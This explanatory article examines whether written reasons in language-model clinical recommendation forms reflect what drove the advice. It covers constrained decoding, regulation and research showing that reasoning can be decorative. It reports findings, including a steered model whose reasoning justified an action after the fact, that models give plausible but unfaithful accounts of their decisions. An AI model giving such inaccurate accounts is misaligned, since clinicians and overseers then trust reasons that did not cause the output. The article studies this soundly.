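# Stated reasons in machine-generated clinical recommendations: what rationale fields add and where they fail as explanations

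## The four fields and what counts as an explanation

Clinical decision support systems are programs that advise health professionals about a particular patient. They warn that two drugs interact, estimate the risk of a complication or suggest a test. Developers now build some of these systems on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which can write reasons for their advice as readily as the advice itself. Some developers therefore require the model to give reasons for each recommendation in named slots, called structured rationale fields here. A full set has four. The observation field holds the patient finding that supposedly prompted the recommendation. The rationale field states the link between that finding and the recommended action. The expected outcome field states what should happen to the patient, and by when, if the clinician follows the advice. The evidence base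 field names the guideline, study or other source that supposedly supports the advice.

Designers intend these fields to help clinicians catch the system's mistakes and judge when to follow it. Their success depends partly on whether the stated reason played any part in producing the recommendation, which no form can establish.

### How a language model fills in a form

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token is, where a token is a word or part of a word. To produce a sentence, software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats. The rule for picking tokens can change the resulting text a good deal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives two continuations of "Once upon a time" from the same model. Always taking the most likely token produces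 a story about a young girl in a small village, while drawing at random from among the more likely tokens produces one in which rivers run backwards and fish learn to fly.

The model generates both the recommendation and its stated reason through this loop, as text likely to follow the text so far.

A schema is a machine-readable description of a form: the names of the fields, the type of value each may hold, and which of them the model must fill. Developers can describe the form in their instructions to the model or enforce it through constrained decoding. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains this method. The software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings of characters are valid. After every token, it works out which tokens could validly come next and sets the probability of all others to zero. For example, an opening brace is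 valid at the start of a record but not halfway through a field's name. In OpenAI's tests, a model specially trained on complicated schemas matched the required form 93% of the time, and adding the constraint raised this to 100%.

Let p(v) be the model's probability for token v, and let V be the set of tokens that the schema permits at that point. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026) gives the constrained probability as q(v) = p(v)/Z for tokens in V and zero for all others, where Z is the sum of p over V. Suppose a field may hold only "withhold" or "continue", and the model gives these words probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, with the other 0.6 spread over words that the schema forbids. Then Z is 0.4, and the probabilities of the two permitted words become 0.75 and 0.25. The rescaling itself uses no information about the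 patient. The constraint has even less effect in a free-text field such as a rationale, because the schema permits almost any string of words there.

So the guarantee is narrow. Anthropic's current developer documentation, *Structured outputs*, lists valid format, correct field types and the presence of required fields. OpenAI warned from the start that the values inside the fields could still be wrong, and *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that output can fit its schema and be factually false. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five small models on 14 form-filling tasks. All five produced valid forms every time with constraints, whereas the weakest two did so 78.6% of the time without them. One task called for a web search and an email. The smaller of the two Llama models supplied both with every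 required part present, and it earned full marks on a measure that counted parts, even though the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Larger models rarely make such crude errors, and Chavan's best model, with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), was almost always right. But a completeness check would have passed that email, and it would pass an equally hollow rationale.

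Field names also affect the output, because they become part of the text that the model continues. Le gave models mathematics problems and a form with one field for reasoning and one for the answer, then changed only the name of the reasoning field, from "steps" to an instruction to solve the problem step by step. On GSM8K, a standard set of arithmetic word problems, one model's accuracy rose from 81.27% to 89.08%, while another's fell from 60.50% to 48.45%. These figures can't be assumed to hold in medicine, but they suggest that adding or renaming a rationale field may change the recommendations as well as the reasons.

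### Two published clinical systems

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *A Holistic Nursing Surveillance Decision Support System for Postoperative Pulmonary Complications*, describe a system for nurses caring for patients after abdominal surgery. A conventional prediction model, developed on the records of about 6,900 patients at one South Korean hospital, estimates the risk of lung complications. A small language model, Google's Gemma-3-4B, then receives the prediction and the patient's details as a list and chooses from 12 fixed nursing actions, such as monitoring oxygen saturation or asking a doctor about a follow-up chest X-ray. It is instructed to return a record with slots for action, evidence and rationale. In the paper's worked example, the action is to monitor oxygen saturation, the evidence is a saturation of 90% against a threshold of 95%, and the rationale is that a level below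 the threshold requires immediate monitoring and intervention.

"Evidence" here means a patient finding, which is an observation in the vocabulary of the four fields. The form has no place to enter a guideline or an expected outcome.

A case that Kim and colleagues print in full shows how the fields can fail to fit together. The patient's highest systolic blood pressure was 151 mmHg. The untrained version of the system recommended monitoring the patient's breathing and gave the blood pressure as evidence, with the rationale that raised blood pressure can accompany respiratory distress. The blood pressure was accurately taken from the record, but the experts still marked the entry as a mismatch. After further training on outputs that experts had approved, the model gave the same blood pressure as evidence for checking how often nurses should measure vital signs, and the experts accepted that.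 Across 100 patients, this training cut the share of incorrect actions from 19.3% to 8.0%. An entry scored five points if action, evidence and interpretation were all correct and one point otherwise, so it is impossible to tell from the totals which field was wrong.

*Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence* (Lu, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for choosing between two treatments for intensive care patients who are struggling to breathe. Some of these patients can receive either high-flow oxygen through the nose or noninvasive ventilation, in which a machine assists breathing through a mask. The team had already built RepFlow-CFR, a model that estimates which treatment is more likely to prevent intubation for each patient. Because clinicians could not see how the model reached its estimates, and it was not constrained to follow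 guidelines, the team added a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as a second stage.

This second model receives a summary of two professional guidelines, RepFlow-CFR's choice, the 50 variables that most influenced that choice, recent measurements such as blood pH and oxygen saturation, and clinical notes from the previous 72 hours. The guideline summary recommends, for example, noninvasive ventilation for a flare-up of chronic obstructive lung disease when blood pH is 7.35 or lower and carbon dioxide pressure is above 45 mmHg. For each of the two treatments, the model returns a recommendation (yes, no or either), a confidence level (high, medium or low) and an explanation, which must be a brief rationale with a guideline reference. A last entry records whether RepFlow-CFR's choice agreed with the guidelines, and why. Three critical care physicians later reviewed 20 of the outputs.

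Here a single field, the explanation, has to contain the patient finding, the link and the source, and an expected outcome is again missing. The explanation sets out why a treatment fits the guidelines, which is separate from how RepFlow-CFR arrived at its own choice. The list of 50 influential variables is better evidence of how RepFlow-CFR chose than anything the language model writes.

Forms of this sort are still in use and vary considerably. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, a design for hospital bedsides, limits the model to three sentences, one each for the clinical picture, the main drivers of the risk estimate and a recommended action. A separate statistical method identifies the drivers, and the model only puts them into words. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), one of the tested set-ups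 has a model select relevant guidelines and fill in a "justification" field. The diagnosis and management plan come in a second stage, whose form has no such field. The justification therefore applies to the choice of guidelines, but a reader could easily take it for a justification of the treatment.

### An invented case

Neither published system fills all four fields, so this section uses an invented vignette, a short written patient case of the kind used in examinations and experiments. A 72-year-old woman in hospital takes lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure and heart failure that belongs to a class called ACE inhibitors. Over three days, her blood potassium rises from 4.8 to 5.9 mmol/L. Lisinopril tends to raise potassium, and high potassium can disturb the rhythm of the heart. An imaginary system returns the following record, in which everything is invented, including the hospital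 guideline.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Withhold lisinopril. |
| Observation | Potassium rose from 4.8 to 5.9 mmol/L in three days. |
| Rationale | Lisinopril reduces the excretion of potassium by the kidneys, so further doses could keep the level high or raise it. |
| Expected outcome | Potassium below 5.5 mmol/L within 48 hours. |
| Evidence base | Hospital guideline on high potassium: withhold ACE inhibitors above 5.5 mmol/L. |

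### Plausible, grounded, faithful, decorative, circular

"Explanation" here can mean an account of why withholding the drug is right for this woman, or an account of why the model's output was "withhold". The rationale in the table reads naturally as both. This double reading obscures several distinct properties of the rationale, and small changes to the case separate them.

A stated reason is plausible if a reader finds it convincing. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that this depends on the reader, since technical vocabulary may convince a layperson while a doctor notices the flaw. A reason is grounded if the patient record or the cited source supports it. If the laboratory reported 4.9 but the model's rationale gives 5.9, the rationale is just as plausible to anyone who doesn't check the chart, but it isn't grounded. Some papers use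 "faithfulness" to mean groundedness, which causes confusion because research on explanation uses the word differently.

In that other sense, a reason is faithful if it correctly reports what drove the model's output. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) takes this definition from earlier work by Jacovi and Goldberg, who ask how accurately an explanation represents the model's reasoning. The misread potassium shows that a faithful reason can be false. If the wrong figure of 5.9 did tip the output towards "withhold", a rationale that cites it accurately reports a mistake, which is valuable because it leads the reader to the error.

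Now suppose that the potassium is back at its true value of 5.9, that the chart has a new line from that morning's ward round, "Plan: hold lisinopril," and that the model bases its output only on this line. It would have recommended "withhold" even with potassium at 4.8. The four fields are the same as before. The rationale is plausible and grounded. It is also useful, because a junior doctor who reads it learns something true about the drug and may order another potassium test. But it is unfaithful, because the potassium played no part in producing the recommendation.

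That hardly matters for this patient. Herrewijnen and colleagues write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", but this seems too strong for a single case, because a doctor who has checked the potassium and knows the drug can safely withhold it, whatever led the model to recommend doing so. Their other proposal, that clinicians should treat a model's reasons as arguments to evaluate, fits the case better. The harm comes with the next patient, whose potassium is also 5.9 but whose chart contains no plan. A doctor who took the rationale as a description of how the system works will expect a warning and not get one.

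Decorative is a word about the text of the reason itself. A stated reason is decorative if it does not influence the recommendation that it accompanies. The ward-round rationale is decorative as well as unfaithful, but the two properties need not go together. Suppose the output did depend on the potassium, and suppose too that the developers could delete the rationale field, or swap its contents for something else, and still get "withhold". The rationale would then name the right cause while having caused nothing. (The order in which the model writes the fields bears on this, because a token can influence only the tokens after it.)

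The term comes from research on chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning text that a model writes before or with its answer. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) altered the numbers in individual steps and measured how much the model's confidence in its final answer changed. On a set of mathematics problems, over 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a large recent model, had almost no effect, including some in which the model appeared to be checking its own work. The percentage should not be applied to a four-slot clinical form, which is very different from a mathematics problem, but the result shows that text can look like reasoning without contributing to the answer.

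A reason is circular if it restates or presupposes the recommendation and adds no independent support. "Withhold lisinopril because lisinopril is not appropriate at present" is an obvious example. "Withhold lisinopril because her potassium is at a level at which lisinopril should be withheld" is harder to spot because it mentions a real finding, but it describes that finding only by repeating the recommendation. A hurried reader may find either sentence plausible, and neither contains anything false if the recommendation is sound.

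### What each field gives a reviewer

A doctor who receives the lisinopril record can check most of it against something outside the system. Checking the observation takes a few seconds, because the doctor only has to see whether the chart shows potassium of 4.8 and then 5.9. An accurate observation may still be a poor selection, because the chart also holds findings that the field leaves out. The evidence base takes longer to check, because the doctor has to confirm both that the guideline exists and that it recommends what the field attributes to it. The doctor cannot check the expected outcome when making the decision, but a blood test two days later can contradict it. A fall in potassium would not prove the rationale right, however, since intravenous fluids or a change of diet might have caused it.

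Readers can check the rationale field's pharmacology in any textbook. The field also implies that the model's output was "withhold" because of the potassium, but nothing in the chart, the guideline or the follow-up can be used to check that claim. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* describes this as a lack of ground truth, because there is no correct explanation to compare with the stated one. It adds that the models' size and their makers' secrecy prevent the use of many technical methods of inspection. Asking the model for a further explanation does not solve the problem. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about that process.

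The reviewer is therefore most at risk of being misled when the rationale is most persuasive. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found models' explanations convincing even when the answers were wrong. A fluent rationale beside a bad recommendation could well encourage overreliance, which means following a system's advice when it is wrong.

Researchers can try to infer what the missing record would show by running a perturbation test, which changes the case or the reasoning text and records whether the output changes. For the lisinopril case, they would set the potassium back to 4.8 wherever it appears, leave the rest of the chart alone and run the system again. If the output is still "withhold", the rise in potassium was not needed to produce it, which is a reason to doubt the rationale. They would have to repeat the test many times, because the same model can return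 different outputs for identical input. A doctor with one patient and one printed record cannot run these tests.

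## Why designers and regulators ask for stated reasons

A doctor cannot tell from one printed record whether its rationale is faithful. There is still a good case for requiring a rationale, and much of that case holds even if the rationale is unfaithful.

If the doctor in the invented case sees only "Withhold lisinopril", they can accept or reject the advice. The observation field also lets them dispute the potassium reading. For example, the nurse may have had trouble drawing the blood without anyone noting it in the chart. Damaged red blood cells leak potassium into the sample, which can make a normal level look high. A doctor who knows about the difficult draw and sees potassium in the observation field will repeat the test before stopping the drug. The field is useful here whether or not the potassium reading influenced the model's output.

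Auditors can also use stated reasons to review past recommendations. Suppose that next year the hospital raises the threshold in its guideline from 5.5 to 6.0 mmol/L. A pharmacist can search the evidence base fields for the old guideline and list the patients who came off a drug for a reason the hospital no longer accepts. An unfaithful entry may still work for this search, but if an auditor uses it to find out why the system made a mistake, it will point the developers to the wrong cause.

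Stated reasons also matter because the clinician who signs an order is responsible for it, and it is hard to justify holding anyone accountable for a judgement whose basis they never saw. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels of autonomy for clinical AI. Once a system prepares orders that software could carry out, they would require a clinician to give explicit, informed authorisation for each case before the order goes out. That authorisation can hardly be informed without some account of the grounds for the order. Ko (2026), a physician who illustrates the argument with two dialysis applications, likewise wants generative systems to have traceable sources and human verification. Both articles argue for how systems should be designed, and experiments with clinicians are needed to test whether reviewers who receive reasons catch more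 errors.

### MYCIN and its missing justifications

Medical software has been able to explain its advice since the 1970s, when Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built MYCIN at Stanford University to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections such as meningitis. Its knowledge consisted of several hundred if-then rules. One rule was that if an organism is rod-shaped, stains Gram-negative and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence that it is *Bacteroides*. The program worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that could do so, then checked whether their conditions were met by applying other rules or asking the doctor.

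When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY to see, in English, the rule the program was trying to apply and the conditions it had already established. Typing WHY again displayed the rule that needed the first rule's conclusion. The HOW command listed the rules that had produced a conclusion the program had already reached. MYCIN took these answers from a record of its own operation, so they were faithful by construction, at least at the level of rules.

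When Teach and Shortliffe surveyed physicians about computer consultation systems in 1981, the physicians rated the ability to explain advice as the most important attribute such a system could have, and they did not insist on perfect accuracy.

William Clancey, who worked in the same group, found these explanations limited when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. His main example in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983) is a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN could display the rule but had no information about the reason for it. Tetracycline binds to calcium in growing teeth and bones and can permanently stain the teeth, a harm doctors consider worth avoiding. The experts who wrote the rule knew this and left it out because the program could give correct advice without it. But a student needs the reason to tell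 when to break the rule. For example, staining may be acceptable if a child has a life-threatening infection and no other drug will work.

Even the order of a rule's conditions could have an unstated reason. One rule checked that the patient was at least 17 before it checked for alcoholism, so that the program would not ask whether a small child was an alcoholic. That purpose was not recorded anywhere WHY could access.

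So MYCIN's explanations were faithful to the rules it had executed but did not justify those rules. A current language model asked about tetracycline will readily give the justification Clancey found missing, discussing calcium, teeth and the balance of harms. But it has no record of executed rules to show what caused its recommendation. A clinician who expects its rationale to come from such a record, as MYCIN's explanations did, will trust the rationale too much.

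### When doctors had to write justifications

The best-known experimental evidence that requiring a reason can improve prescribing comes from a trial in which doctors wrote the reasons. Meeker and colleagues published it in *JAMA* in 2016 as *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*. They randomly assigned 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to receive none, one, two or all three of the interventions below for 18 months. They measured how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics for respiratory infections that antibiotics do not help, such as influenza and acute bronchitis. All the clinicians, including those in the control practices, first received education about the prescribing guidelines.

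One intervention suggested alternative treatments on screen. Another sent clinicians regular emails comparing their prescribing with that of the best performers. The third, "accountable justification", prompted anyone ordering an antibiotic at such a visit to type a reason. The software placed the reason in the patient's record as an antibiotic justification note, where colleagues could see it. If the clinician typed nothing, the note read "no justification given". A clinician who cancelled the antibiotic did not have to write anything.

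| Intervention | Prescribing rate at start | Rate at month 18 | Extra fall compared with control, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 (−0.1 to 7.8) |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 (2.9 to 9.1) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 (1.6 to 6.9) |

Accountable justification and peer comparison had statistically significant effects, but suggested alternatives did not. The control rate also fell by 11 points, perhaps because of the education or because clinicians knew researchers were watching, so the justification note accounts for only part of the fall in its group. The note's effect faded after the prompts stopped. Linder and colleagues (2017) followed the practices for another year and found that the rate rose from 6.1% to 10.2% where clinicians had previously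 had to justify themselves, while it kept falling in the control practices, from 14.2% to 11.8%.

The trial gives little support for the idea that a model will recommend better treatment if it has to give reasons. A doctor who has to put "patient wanted antibiotics" in a record that colleagues will read may decide not to prescribe, and could easily cancel the order in the trial. The trial measured prescriptions, not whether the notes were true, so it could have succeeded even if every note clinicians wrote was a poor one. A language model has no reputation among colleagues to protect, so embarrassment does not deter it, and it will fill in the field for a bad recommendation as fluently as for a good one.

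Le's experiment with field names suggests that a rationale field could still change a model's recommendations in another way, for better or worse. In a closer analogue of the Meeker trial, the doctor would write a reason for accepting or overriding the system's advice, and other doctors would read it. Accountability might also influence developers, who know that hospitals can inspect the stored rationales, but the trial did not test that.

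### What US law asks

In the United States, giving reasons can help decision support software avoid regulation as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some of this software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from the device rules that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces. FDA (2026) explains that software must meet four criteria to qualify. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace, it must work with medical information such as laboratory results and guidelines, and it must support or make recommendations to a health professional. Under Criterion 4, the developer must intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis for such recommendations" and not rely primarily on them.

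A developer does not break the law by leaving reasons out of its software's output, but the software then remains a device, and the developer must meet the FDA's device requirements. This gives developers a commercial incentive to include a rationale field, apart from any benefit to patients.

The current guidance on these criteria is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). FDA issued a revision on 6 January 2026 and a slightly corrected version on 29 January. The guidance does not bind developers, who may satisfy the statute in other ways. For Criterion 4, FDA recommends that developers state the intended users and patients, identify the input data, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. It also recommends that the output give relevant facts about the patient and note any missing data. FDA warns against information overload and suggests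 putting the details that matter most to the decision first.

These recommendations cover much of what the observation and evidence base fields contain, and also a good deal that those fields leave out. The invented lisinopril record, for example, has no information about validation or about data the system expected but did not find. The FDA does not, however, ask for an expected outcome field.

FDA also holds that software for urgent decisions cannot meet Criterion 4, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. The agency expects time pressure to increase automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis therefore remains a device, however good its explanation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's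 analysis, notes that the January revision moved this limit from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4 without changing the agency's overall approach, and that FDA still has not settled which decisions count as time-critical.

That uncertainty would affect the lisinopril system. Its inputs look acceptable, since FDA counts a single potassium result as medical information and lists software that interprets daily blood panels as an example of a non-device. FDA would normally expect a set of options rather than the single instruction "Withhold lisinopril", but it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It is less clear whether a potassium of 5.9 leaves enough time for review. Depending on the patient, a doctor might reasonably deal with it in the next ten minutes or leave it until the afternoon.

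Under the statute, Criterion 4 requires a basis that someone can review, not a faithful account of the software. The difference hardly mattered for older software. One of FDA's acceptable examples is software that matches patients with end-stage kidney disease to the criteria in practice guidelines, and a developer who shows the match has also shown how the software works. With a language model, the guideline may support the recommendation without having influenced it.

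Parts of the guidance seem to assume faithfulness. FDA describes an unacceptable program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. Among its faults, the program doesn't tell the professional the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". Read literally, that phrase refers to the variables that drove the output, so a rationale that named the wrong ones would not satisfy it. But the guidance describes no test a developer could use to show that the named variables had any influence. FDA's other unacceptable example, a ranked list of depression treatments, fails because of defects in the information available for review: the user can't see the full study reports or which studies best match the patient. A language model's rationale could probably pass on most of these points if it were accurate and well sourced, even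 if it played no part in producing the recommendation. Covington lists AI among the subjects the revision does not address, and the guidance mentions AI techniques only as one example of a method that developers should summarise.

### The 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, FDA published the discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* and invited comments until 19 October under docket FDA-2026-N-7874. The paper changes no policy and is neither draft nor final guidance. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) suggests that formal policy may be months or years away. The firm also notes that FDA leaves open which generative functions count as devices, so FDA's paper does not settle how Criterion 4 applies to language models.

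For functions that qualify as devices, FDA is considering a grid that rates risk by what the function does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by how much harm a wrong output could cause. The ability to review an output counts as a factor in risk. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), another law firm's summary, notes FDA's concern about measurement and diagnostic functions whose users may have no independent way to tell whether an output is correct.

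For evidence, the FDA mainly proposes to assess these devices somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, by testing their competence and then confirming it in real or realistic practice. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices* that the agency cites two studies that describe generative AI as too opaque for the current device framework and recommend this approach. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Innolitics, lists ten elements that the tests might cover, including clinical knowledge, dose calculation, false confidence and performance across patient groups. The list does not include the faithfulness of stated reasons, and the closest element is robustness, which involves rephrasing or reordering the input to see whether the device still performs reliably.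 A perturbation test of the rationale would use similar methods but would also compare changes in the output with the reasons given. The FDA paper therefore relies mostly on measured performance and does not require a faithful account of the device's reasons or, as a general rule, a reviewable basis for its output.

RAPS's *GenAI* counted more than 500 comments, whose advice differed widely. Two positions bear on who should be responsible for a recommendation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks FDA to apply the statutory exclusions first and to let the risk rating reflect whether a human reviews the output and how qualified that person is. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for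 safety and performance, because the makers are best placed to evaluate their tools. The provider groups have a point that arguments for rationale fields tend to overlook. A doctor who reads the reasons for one recommendation can judge it, but learns little about how the tool performs across thousands of patients. Before a doctor's review lowers a product's risk rating, someone should show that the review works.

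### What EU law asks

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, which include most clinical decision support that needs an outside body's approval under EU medical device law. Article 13 requires providers to make such a system transparent enough for the hospitals and clinics that deploy it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover accuracy, known limitations and, "where applicable", the system's capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Because of that qualification, Article 13 does not require every system to explain each recommendation.

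Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. Like Article 13, it is mainly about giving people what they need for review. Neither article explicitly requires a stated reason to report what drove the model's output, although a misleading rationale would make correct interpretation harder.

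Article 86 comes closer to requiring a true causal account. It gives people who are significantly and adversely affected by a decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer must provide this explanation, and it concerns the deployer's decision, so a hospital could truthfully explain that a doctor had considered the software's advice along with a blood test without knowing how the model arrived at that advice. The right also applies only to systems in the Act's Annex III, which includes emergency patient triage and public authorities' decisions about eligibility for healthcare services. A system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, as the lisinopril system would probably be, is not covered.

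Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. Articles 13 and 14 were to apply from the same day for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones Articles 13 and 14 to 2 December 2027 at the latest for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 at the latest for devices. It does not postpone Article 86, but it postpones the rules that define high-risk systems, on which Article 86 depends. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Articles 13 and 14 would not apply to them directly. Developers should check the dates in the consolidated text of the Act before relying on them.

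### Whether validation should carry the weight

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that existing methods cannot give a trustworthy explanation of a single decision, and that the explanations they do give may falsely reassure clinicians. One of their examples is a heat map showing which parts of a chest X-ray most influenced a model's diagnosis of pneumonia. The highlighted area may contain cloudy lung tissue, the edge of the heart and some quirk of the scanner. The map does not show which of these mattered, and doctors will tend to assume that the model responded to the same thing they would have. Ghassemi and her colleagues would reserve explanation methods for debugging and auditing whole systems, and would have clinicians rely on thorough validation of a system's performance on many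 and varied patients.

They were writing before chatbots reached clinics. Unlike a heat map, a written rationale names the feature that supposedly mattered, so a doctor can check it against the chart. But a language model's rationale is just more generated text, whereas a heat map is computed from the model's response to the image. The danger of false reassurance could well be greater with the rationale, because it leaves the doctor less to interpret.

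The usual reply is that a clinician can't tell from validation results alone whether to follow a recommendation for a particular patient. Suppose a validation study of the lisinopril system found that 920 of 1,000 recommendations were right. A doctor then knows how often the system was right in the study, but not whether it is right today. That rate also may not hold if the patient differs from those in the study, for example because she is on dialysis. To decide when to overrule the system, the doctor needs information about the case, and the rationale fields are one place to get it.

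The reply holds only if the fields look different when the recommendation is wrong. Suppose that the observation field contradicts the chart in 50 of the 80 wrong recommendations and in only 30 of the 920 right ones. If a doctor sets aside the 80 recommendations with contradictions, the error rate falls from 8% overall to about 3% among the remaining 920. If contradictions are equally common in right and wrong recommendations, checking takes just as long but leaves the error rate at 8%. A validation study could determine which is true of a given system by scoring the fields along with the recommendations.

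## How a stated reason can be circular or come after the decision

If a language model writes its recommendation before its rationale, the rationale continues text that already contains the recommendation. A supporting argument is a likely continuation whether the recommendation is right or wrong, so the rationale for a bad recommendation can look much like the rationale for a good one.

### Two orders of writing

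Let x be everything the model receives (the chart, the instructions and the form), a the recommendation and r the rationale. If the recommendation stands at the top of the form, the software samples

a ~ p(a | x), then r ~ p(r | a, x),

where the bar means "given". The rationale does not appear in the first expression, so no word of it can have influenced the recommendation. Such a rationale is decorative by construction. It may still be faithful, but nothing in the procedure makes it so.

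If the rationale stands at the top, the software samples

r ~ p(r | x), then a ~ p(a | r, x).

A rationale written before the recommendation can influence it, but may not. Suppose the probability of "withhold" is 0.97 whether the field contains the rationale about potassium, an irrelevant sentence about the patient's diet, or nothing. In that case, the rationale made no difference to the recommendation.

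A doctor cannot tell from the finished record whether the system generated the recommendation or the rationale first; only the developer can say. For any probability distribution over pairs of recommendation a and rationale r given input x, p(a | x) p(r | a, x) equals p(r | x) p(a | r, x), so either order could produce the same pairs equally often. Software can also rearrange the fields for display.

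A rationale written after the recommendation cannot affect it, but asking for one can, because the request is part of the model's input. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) told 13 models to state an answer immediately and then justify it, and compared this with asking for the answer alone. Accuracy rose in about 85% of 117 combinations of model and benchmark. On one set of school competition problems, the accuracy of Llama-3.3 with 70 billion parameters rose from 19.8% to 28.7%. This gain does not depend on the justification being written, since the software can stop the model straight after the answer. Deleting a rationale field also removes the request for a rationale, so if the recommendations then change, that does not show that the text in the field mattered.

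### Models that reason before they fill in the form

Many current models write a long chain of thought, z, before they write any field, so field order sets the order of only the last few lines of a much longer text. If the recommendation comes first on the form, the software samples z from p(z | x), then the recommendation a from p(a | z, x), then the rationale r from p(r | a, z, x). Reasons in z may have shaped the recommendation, and the rationale field may repeat those reasons or give different ones. If the rationale comes first on the form, it still follows the decision when z already contains "so withhold lisinopril".

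The answer seems to settle at very different points within z. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and made it answer at once. For Qwen3-4B, a small model, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of questions, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. The answer almost never changed when the task was to pick one software tool from a fixed list, which resembles the South Korean nursing system's choice among 12 fixed actions.

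Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied two models using a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal numerical state. Before the first word of reasoning, the probe could predict whether the model would use a tool. It scored above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team then altered the internal state to push the model towards or away from using a tool. This reversed the action in up to 79% of cases, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. An unrelated alteration of similar size did not reverse any actions.

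In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without intervention, the model replied that it could not play music. After the researchers intervened, the model went over the same facts in its reasoning but concluded that it should set the volume to 100. The intervention caused this action, and the written reasoning supplied a justification for it.

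Other results suggest that a model's answer is not always settled before it reasons. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, argue that a probe may detect the word a model is about to write rather than a settled answer. In a synthetic puzzle, just before a model named a wrong candidate, their probe recovered that candidate 96.6% of the time and the final answer only 22.1%, close to chance. With a different model and exam questions, the final answer was easier to recover than the candidate. Their objection applies less to Esakkiraja and colleagues, who probed before any reasoning and also changed the action. But in *Why2Speak* (2026), for the first three-quarters of the reasoning, a probe did no better than one given only the text, and its score rose to 0.976 only at the end. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that a model stopped after its first step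 could give fewer than 4% of the answers it eventually got right.

The most likely explanation is that some tasks need more intermediate work than others. Stopping lisinopril at a potassium of 5.9 looks more like picking a tool, while adjusting four interacting drugs to a patient's kidney function looks more like a long calculation. This is a guess, and developers would have to check it for their own system.

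In diffusion language models, a field's position doesn't determine when it is written, because the models fill in words throughout the text over repeated passes. In a fact-checking experiment, *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) found that one such model, LLaDA-8B, settled on its verdict within the first few passes whether the form put the verdict or the justification first. Forcing these models to complete fields from top to bottom can also make them less accurate. In *DConstrain* (2026), it reduced one model's accuracy at filling in software commands from 81.6% to 72.7%, and another's from 81.6% to 37.3%.

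### What forms do to the answers

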